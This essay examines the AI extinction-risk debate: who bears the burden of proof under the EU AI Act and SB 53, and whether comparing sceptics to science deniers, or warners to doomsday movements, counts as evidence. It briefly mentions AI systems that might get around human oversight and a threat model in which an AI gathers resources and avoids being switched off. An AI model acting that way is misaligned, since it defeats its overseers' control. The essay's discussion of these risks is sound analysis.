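The dispute is about whether to impose costly restrictions before better evidence is available. A government that won't restrict a model until someone measures its marginal risk has put the burden of persuasion on those who warn of danger. Casper and his co-authors point to bias in the evidence, which is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as reassurance. But that bias doesn't show that any particular restriction is worth its cost.

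### What the law demands

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, and treats it as a possible source of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the Union. The company bears the burden on this first question. It can dispute the classification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but the classification stands unless the company persuades the European Commission.

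A company that loses the argument can still release and sell the model without the Commission's permission, but it has to test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. After evaluating a model, the Commission can require further safeguards only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which puts much of the burden back on the regulator. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to go ahead only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable.

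California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties from a company that breaks these rules, but it cannot block a model's release just because nobody has shown that the model is safe.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
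|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Permission needed before release | No | No |
| What the regulator needs in order to act | For extra safeguards, a substantiated concern about systemic risk | A breach of the law |

Companies can comply with both laws using much the same paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers systemic risks under the European law and catastrophic risks under the Californian one in a single process. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, but also to some internal ones that might get around human oversight.

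Neither law requires a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, so a company can release a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. The European Commission does have more power to step in after the release. The companies' own promises about safety cases are stricter as written, but the companies can change them, as Anthropic did in February.

OpenAI has proposed writing the main elements of state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into U.S. federal law and barring states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have one set of duties instead of several. But if the federal law let companies release models that nobody had shown to be safe, states could no longer put the burden of proof on developers.

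## Comparisons with science denial and doomsday movements

Many people try to end arguments about AI risk with a comparison. Those who warn of extinction compare sceptics to tobacco companies and climate change deniers, while sceptics compare the warnings to prophecies of the end of the world. Listeners already know that the tobacco companies and the prophets were wrong, so a listener who accepts either comparison may see no need to examine the arguments.

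### What counts as denialism

According to *Manifestation of Health Denialism in Attitudes toward COVID-19 Vaccination*, the Hoofnagle brothers, a lawyer and a physiologist, introduced the concept of denialism in 2007. They defined it as the use of rhetoric to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) described five features that public health scientists could use to recognize it.

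| Feature | What denialists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy claims | Say that scientists agree because they are plotting together | A Philip Morris report blamed the evidence against smoking on an "anti-smoking industry" |
| Fake experts | Promote supposed experts whose views contradict established knowledge | Philip Morris recruited scientists to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke |
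| Selective evidence | Cite isolated papers, or attack only the weakest papers on the other side | Campaigners against vaccines cite a study of 12 children, although 10 of its 13 authors withdrew the suggested link with autism |
| Impossible demands | Ask research for something it can't deliver | Climate deniers complain that there are no accurate temperature records from before the thermometer |
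| Fallacies | Use straw men, false analogies and the like | Pro-smoking groups call their opponents Nazis because Hitler supported some anti-smoking campaigns |

In the early 1990s Philip Morris made an impossible demand for proof by promoting a rule that an odds ratio of 2 or less was too weak to show that something causes a disease. An odds ratio compares the odds of disease among people exposed to something with the odds among people who aren't. It measures the size of an effect, and a large study can firmly establish a small effect. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 get a disease without breathing smoke and 15 in 1,000 get it after breathing smoke. The odds ratio is only about 1.5, but among ten million exposed people the smoke would cause 50,000 extra cases. Philip Morris's rule would have excluded the evidence for all of them. People make a similar mistake when they ignore every argument with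 a likelihood ratio below 2. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence rather than the size of an effect, but ignoring those arguments also discards whatever they would have shown together.

Diethelm and McKee's definition of denialism depends on an overwhelming scientific consensus, and all their examples involve one. Selective use of evidence is bad reasoning in any dispute, but it is denial only when there is an established finding to reject. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* makes the same distinction, treating scepticism about new or questionable evidence as a healthy part of science. A more recent definition, quoted in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, also requires that the denialist be deliberately creating the impression of a debate, which is hard to prove without something like a company's internal documents.

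The label "denialist" matters because Diethelm and McKee advise scientists who face denialists to stop debating the subject and expose the tactics instead. This is sensible when the subject is whether HIV causes AIDS, but when the science is unsettled, it allows each side to stop answering the other. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* warns that false accusations can damage public trust in science, and that denialism is hard to distinguish from criticism when the critics come from another discipline. The AI dispute also crosses disciplines, since it involves engineers, philosophers, economists and linguists.

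West (2016), writing on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, argues that Diethelm and McKee's framework is not testable enough. Climate sceptics have a reason to dislike the framework, but the complaint has some merit. Diethelm and McKee require only "some or all" of the features, and they don't check how often people on the right side of a dispute also show them.

### Sceptics as science deniers

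In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) adapts a definition of climate change denial to AI, so that denying AI risk means dismissing or unreasonably doubting the scientific consensus about it. He describes sceptics who haven't read the literature, are experts in the wrong field, or depend on building AI for their income, and he sorts sceptics' objections into six groups.

He calls it denialism to reject the risks of existing AI systems, but concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence. The evidence about superintelligence is weaker, and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. This concession takes extinction almost entirely out of the comparison, because nobody has built the systems that might cause it.

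But Yampolskiy doesn't keep to this concession. He later calls the legitimacy of the risk undeniable and says that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. He considers the strongest argument to be that somebody could design a dangerous AI system on purpose. That is a good argument that a catastrophe is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

His evidence for a consensus is also weak. He cites open letters with thousands of signatures and agreement among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. When sceptics reply that most AI researchers aren't worried, he says that they misrepresent those researchers. He also calls the point irrelevant, because 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it. But if he counts expert agreement as evidence of danger, he has to take expert disagreement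 into account too. Surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives extinction a 5% to 10% chance don't show a consensus for either side.

Yampolskiy borrows Seth Baum's distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, and politicized scepticism, which has some other aim. In 2018 Baum, who studies global catastrophes, considered whether AI companies might copy the tobacco industry, which had kept the science looking unsettled to avoid regulation. He thought the conditions for this existed, since large companies might have profits to protect, there was plenty of honest doubt for them to exploit, and the uncertainty about an unprecedented technology could last a long time.

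Baum found only hints that this was happening. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, because inflated promises about AI had led to funding cuts before. A few executives, including Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg, had played down the danger. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

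A motive for disputing a risk doesn't show who is right. If a company would pay for doubts about AI risk whether or not the risk was real, those doubts have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they aren't evidence either way. A reader should then ignore them, but she shouldn't raise her estimate of the danger because the company paid for them.

### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

In late 2025 the phrase "AI denialism" came into use in a different dispute. Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI and had no part in the forecasting project discussed earlier, complained in Big Think about pundits who said that AI progress was stalling, that its output was "slop", and that the boom was a bubble. He thought society was in denial, the first stage of grief, because people feared losing their position as the most intelligent species. He called talk of a bubble a defence mechanism in VentureBeat's *AI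 denial is becoming an enterprise risk*.

He had good evidence that AI was improving quickly. In a survey from around the start of 2020, computer scientists gave AI a 75% chance of being able to write simple programs by 2033. In 2025 GPT-5 got a perfect score in the world finals of a university programming contest and beat every human team. Anyone who still says that AI systems can't write code is rejecting an established finding, and "denialism" is a fair word for that. But this progress doesn't settle whether the boom is a bubble, since internet shares crashed in 2000 even though the internet was real and growing fast.

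In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters, Richard Stevens pointed out that Louis Rosenberg had shifted from denialism, which means rejecting established facts, to denial, which is a common reaction to bad news. Rosenberg's article also didn't name anyone who held the views it attacked. Stevens thinks the label "denialist" prejudices readers against critics before they hear what the critics say.

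Stevens is right about the difference between denial and denialism, which doesn't depend on his views about biology. He is a fellow of the Discovery Institute and writes in support of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. A reader might be tempted to dismiss him for this, since Diethelm and McKee include creationism among their examples of denialism.

The linguist Emily Bender objected on different grounds. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), she rejects the assumption that critics of AI must be frightened or ill-informed. She doesn't accept the terms of debate set by AI's promoters or by people who expect doom, and she wants to draw attention to the harm done in producing and using these systems, such as the theft of artists' work.

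This dispute is mostly about what AI can do and whom it serves, so it has little bearing on whether AI will cause extinction. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project doubted that AI would kill nearly everyone this century, but they did not deny that it would become very capable.

### Warnings as apocalyptic religion

Sceptics use labels too. *Nature*'s editors described talk of extinction as fearmongering, and *AI Risks* (2023) calls the people who warn of it "doomsayers". It raises the concern that their predictions will distract people from putting safeguards on AI, but that concern doesn't bear on how likely extinction is.

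*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate studying philosophy and religion, compares evangelical Christians who expect the world to end soon with climate scientists and AI researchers. It argues that because predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, a new one deserves trust only if the people making it can say how it differs from the old ones and why that makes it more reliable.

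Climate scientists pass this test, while evangelicals who rely on the Bible fail it. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten were consistent with the observed rate. The essay places AI researchers nearer to the evangelicals, partly because of the researchers' record and partly because of what they predict.

In 1973 a British report on AI research found that most people in the field were disappointed with the previous 25 years. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation Project, which had achieved little when it ended in 1992. These are good reasons to doubt a confident date for superintelligence. But forecasters have since underestimated progress too, as the survey about simple programs shows, and someone can be wrong about when AI will become powerful without being wrong about whether powerful AI is dangerous.

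The essay relies on the scholar Robert Geraci for the content of the predictions. He compared popular books on AI and robotics with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the apocalypse. The ancient believers felt alienated from the world and expected God to end history, create a new world and resurrect them in glorious new bodies. In the modern books, evolution takes God's place and people upload their minds into machines.

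Most of this resemblance concerns paradise. Soares expects AI to kill everyone and does not promise new bodies afterwards, so the parallel fits AI's most enthusiastic promoters much better than him. It also fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom better, since he has written about the attractions of a posthuman life as well as the dangers of AI. Even when the parallel fits, it suggests only where an idea came from, and people can get a true idea from an unreliable source.

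The essay's author acknowledges this weakness. The author is 95% confident that the parallel exists but doesn't know how much it should reduce the credibility of the warnings, so the argument lacks the likelihood ratio it needs. The author also admits to being extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious narrative.

The essay also notes that every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, but survivors would see that record however high the risk had been. Similarly, in the dispute over colliders, any observers would find that Earth had survived. The record of warnings about wars and epidemics is more informative because people can survive these disasters and record that a warning was correct.

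### What one failed prediction shows

In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten about a popular argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He called it the coffeepocalypse argument, and thought it no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. The argument is also wrong about coffee. The kings and queens in the example feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander points out that people did use them to organize the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

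Alexander looked for a better argument behind the example. It might illustrate the principle that new technologies rarely go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. It may instead be meant to remind listeners of many groundless panics, but an opponent can respond by listing dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Anyone relying on the list of panics has to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has.

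History contains at least one false alarm whether or not AI is dangerous, so citing one has a likelihood ratio of 1. A false alarm picked at random would be slightly stronger evidence. If a reader knows of 100 comparable alarms, 90 of which were false, then by Laplace's rule the chance that the next one is false is 91 in 102, or 89.2%. If she then picks another past alarm at random and finds that it was false, the chance rises to 89.3%.

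Alexander then noticed the same fault in an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell, who worries about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The example is a reason not to be certain that superintelligence is impossible, but few sceptics claim to be certain. As Alexander says, you can be very confident that you won't win the lottery even though somebody else did.

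A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested a more plausible rule, that most threats don't come true if the people describing them gain from being believed. This rule at least gives a reason for doubt, as with a salesman who frightens customers with stories about lightning and then sells them lightning rods.

Another reader took the coffee example to mean that high-status people often panic about subjects they barely understand. That reader thought this partly explained common worries about AI, such as lost jobs, but not the fears of Hinton, Russell and Bengio. Someone suggested that a closer comparison for those three would be the Manhattan Project scientists who feared that nuclear weapons might lead to human extinction.

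False alarms are also hard to count because successful prevention looks like a false alarm afterwards. Programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread dates in the year 2000, little went wrong, and some people now cite the episode as an example of experts panicking over nothing. But one commenter recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare and also had little trouble, so it isn't obvious whether the episode was a false alarm or a successful prevention.

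### The five features on both sides

Suppose we overlook the missing consensus and apply Diethelm and McKee's features to both camps anyway.

**Conspiracy claims.** *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block open-source competitors. Yampolskiy accuses the industry of playing down the danger, as the tobacco and oil companies did. Neither accusation is a conspiracy theory in the relevant sense, since a company can follow its interests without plotting with anyone, and Diethelm and McKee accept that some conspiracies are real. Such an accusation becomes a conspiracy theory when it covers a whole community. Some people online claim that everyone who warns of extinction is lying to promote AI companies, and it would be just as bad to claim that every sceptic was lying to protect a salary.

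Strictly speaking, the dispute over superintelligence can't have fake experts, because there is little established knowledge for them to contradict. If a fake expert is just someone who speaks outside their field, both sides have them. Yampolskiy complains about psychologists and web developers who dismiss the danger, while one of the most quoted estimates of the danger comes from Elon Musk, a businessman.

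Diethelm and McKee also mention attacks on real experts, and both camps do badly here. Yampolskiy quotes sceptics who have called people like him "fearmongers", "alchemists" and "AI weenies". *Varieties of Doom* describes a routine from the other side, in which the speaker asks for an opponent's probability of doom and laughs if it is too low. If it is around 5%, he asks how the opponent can gamble with everyone's lives. He calls anyone who won't support a ban on research a monster.

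Yampolskiy says that many sceptics have encountered only the weaker arguments for danger, or have found a flaw in one route to catastrophe and rejected all the others too. He is right to object, but he also lists some sceptical arguments only by nicknames, such as "Emus" and "Gilligan's Island", and declares them too weak to describe. Readers can't tell from the nicknames whether the arguments are that weak, although he does refer readers to people who have answered them.

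Both sides of the dispute over AI risk can make impossible demands for proof. Russell has collected remarks by AI researchers that he expects them to regret, including one that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. Anyone who insists on such a precedent is asking for a catastrophe as proof that catastrophes can happen. Yampolskiy wants developers to show that their AI will be safe whatever its abilities, whatever people use it for and however long it runs. He compares this to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone, which he calls impractical, and says the best we can hope for is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. So by his own account, no developer could meet his standard. He could defend it as a reason not to build such systems at all, but then he should argue openly for a ban.

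Both sides of the dispute over AI risk have used fallacies. One argument Russell lists for dismissing the risk is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Yampolskiy answers people who think superintelligence is very unlikely by multiplying a tiny probability by the infinite value of the universe, an argument that would also justify giving in to Pascal's mugger.

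A critic who wants to find denialist habits can find most of them in either camp, as we should expect in any large dispute. If 100 people speak for a position and each has a 5% chance of committing some blatant fallacy, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.4%. To learn which camp reasons worse, someone would have to count the faults in a random sample of arguments from each, and even a clear result would be better evidence about the people making the arguments than about AI.

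### Where the comparisons break down

| | Smoking and cancer | A biblical prophecy of the end | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Overwhelmingly agree on the danger | Outside the movement, hardly anyone accepts it | Disagree |
| Mechanism | Evidence from large numbers of smokers | None that anyone can test | A theory that researchers can partly test on existing systems |
| Financial interest | Mainly on the side of doubt | Varies | On both sides |

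Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, which undermines both comparisons. There is no consensus about extinction for sceptics to defy. People who warn of extinction have the support of some of the researchers who created modern AI, while doomsday prophets have not had such support from the relevant scientists.

The essay on apocalyptic claims is right that climate scientists have a better mechanism for their predictions. They can measure how greenhouse gases trap heat, and their predictions assume that this will continue. The case for extinction by AI depends on a less certain mechanism, in which a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yampolskiy says there are economic and game-theoretic reasons to expect this. LeCun replies that evolution gave humans such drives and that engineers have no reason to build them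 into machines. No experiment can test a doomsday date derived from the Book of Revelation, but experiments on existing AI systems can provide some evidence about whether Yampolskiy or LeCun is right. The results may not apply to much more capable systems.

The tobacco comparison is weakest on financial motive. A cigarette company had little to gain by warning that cigarettes were deadly. AI companies may want to avoid regulation, but they may also benefit when customers and investors hear that their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Yampolskiy expected people whose careers depend on AI to resist the idea that it is unsafe. Some do, but Amodei and Hubinger, whose company sells AI, have issued some of the best-known warnings. Their statements could be honest admissions against their interest or a kind of advertising. A reader who can't tell which should give them less weight without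 assuming they are false.

### Resemblance as evidence

A resemblance to false movements can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how common the shared trait is among movements that turned out to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of false doomsday movements claim that outsiders don't understand the danger, and that 50% of correct minority warnings do. The trait then favours the view that the movement is false by a ratio of 1.8, which is less than one bit of evidence. Someone who had given the movement's claim a 10% chance of being true should lower it to 5.8%.

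The trait's absence would be much stronger evidence. Only 10% of the false movements lack it, compared with 50% of the correct ones, so its absence favours the movement by a ratio of 5 to 1 and would raise a 10% probability that the movement is correct to 36%. Critics who report only the resemblances they found, and not the ones they looked for and didn't find, may therefore leave out the more important evidence.

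The traits that people usually mention, such as urgency, private jargon and devotion to the cause, tend to occur together in any small group that believes in a great danger, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence. Five independent traits, each with a ratio of 1.8, would have a combined ratio of about 19 and would reduce a probability of 10% to 0.6%. Boisjoly and his four colleagues, who were right about the O-rings, were a small, insistent group whose warnings irritated the people in charge.

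Nobody has reliable figures on how often such traits appear in false movements and in correct ones. Movements that wrongly predicted a disaster are easy to identify once the date has passed. Correct warnings are easier to miss, because people forget that a view was once held by a minority after everyone has accepted it. The first doctors to warn about smoking, for example, don't look like a fringe movement today. A list drawn up from memory will therefore include too few correct warnings, which makes the usual traits look like stronger evidence against a movement than they are.

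Refusing to learn from failure would be a more useful trait to look for, because correct movements rarely share it. In the 1840s the American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ was about to return, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some of them decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven. One can ask people who warn about AI what they expected to have happened by now, and whether they changed their minds if it didn't. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project named events that would make them much less worried, which Miller's more stubborn followers never did. Sceptics should also say which abilities they thought AI would not have by now, and whether they changed their minds if it has them.

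### Choosing the comparison after the verdict

People usually judge a claim before they decide what it resembles. Someone who finds talk of extinction ridiculous will think of Miller, while someone convinced by it will think of the tobacco companies. Both comparisons may be accurate, but people would have made them whether or not AI was dangerous.

Suppose a critic knows of 20 failed doomsday movements. Each independently has a 15% chance of strikingly resembling the warnings about AI if the warnings are false, and a 10% chance if they are true. A resemblance to one movement chosen in advance would therefore be 1.5 times as likely if the warnings were false as if they were true. But the critic searches all 20 and reports any match. His chance of finding at least one is 96% if the warnings are false and 88% if they are true, a ratio of only 1.1. A longer list of movements would bring the ratio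 even closer to 1.

A critic who wanted to compare a movement fairly with doomsday cults would write down the traits that matter before looking at any movement. The critic would then take cases from someone else's list, including warnings that came true, and report every case checked. This would take a lot of patience, and the result would probably be much less quotable than a simple comparison to a cult.

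### Testing a method on movements known to be wrong

Movements known to be wrong are better used to test methods of argument. The reader takes the method someone has used to support a claim, applies it to a movement she knows is mistaken, and sees what conclusion it leads to.

Treating every argument on a list as independent, and doubling the odds of the conclusion for each, can make a false claim look almost certain. People who believe that the Earth is only a few thousand years old have long lists of supposed anomalies, such as too little dust on the Moon or a magnetic field that is weakening too fast for an old planet. A reader who starts by giving a young Earth one chance in a million would be 99.9% sure of it after thirty such anomalies, because thirty doublings multiply the odds by about a billion. Since the method fails here, she shouldn't trust it for thirty arguments about AI either.

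The test also helps a reader find the fault in the case for a young Earth. The anomalies come from a one-sided search that leaves out all the evidence for an old Earth, and several may rest on the same mistaken assumption. If she corrects for both problems, she no longer concludes that the Earth is young, and she can make the same corrections to a list of arguments about AI.

Some arguments in this dispute fail the test quickly. Yampolskiy wants people to rely on specialists in AI safety rather than on AI researchers in general. But if we always trusted the specialists in a subject, we would have to believe in astrology, because astrologers overwhelmingly agree that it works. He needs another reason to trust safety researchers, such as a record of successful predictions. The coffeepocalypse argument also fails. In 1950, someone could have used it to argue that cigarettes were harmless, since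 people had once worried about coffee.

The test detects a method that itself leads to a false conclusion, even when the reader follows it properly and gives it accurate information. Creationists also use arithmetic and quote from books, but that is no reason to give up either practice.

A method can also pass by rejecting every warning. Ignoring any small group that predicts disaster gives the right answer about Miller, but it would also have meant ignoring Boisjoly. The reader therefore has to include some warnings that came true when she tests a method. If using it leads her to accept 16 out of 20 correct warnings and 2 out of 20 false ones, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 8. If it leads her to accept all 40, or none of them, it can't help her distinguish correct warnings from false ones.

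A researcher who tests a method on historical cases already knows how they turned out, so she may adjust the method until it gives the right answers. One precaution is to settle the method first and ask somebody else to apply it to cases she hasn't seen.

If a method fails, the arguments that depend on it lose their support, but their conclusion may still be true. Someone could add up thirty bad reasons to expect a flood, and the flood could still happen. A reader who raised their estimate of a claim's probability from 1% to 40% because of a faulty method should return to 1%, then consider any arguments that don't rely on that method.
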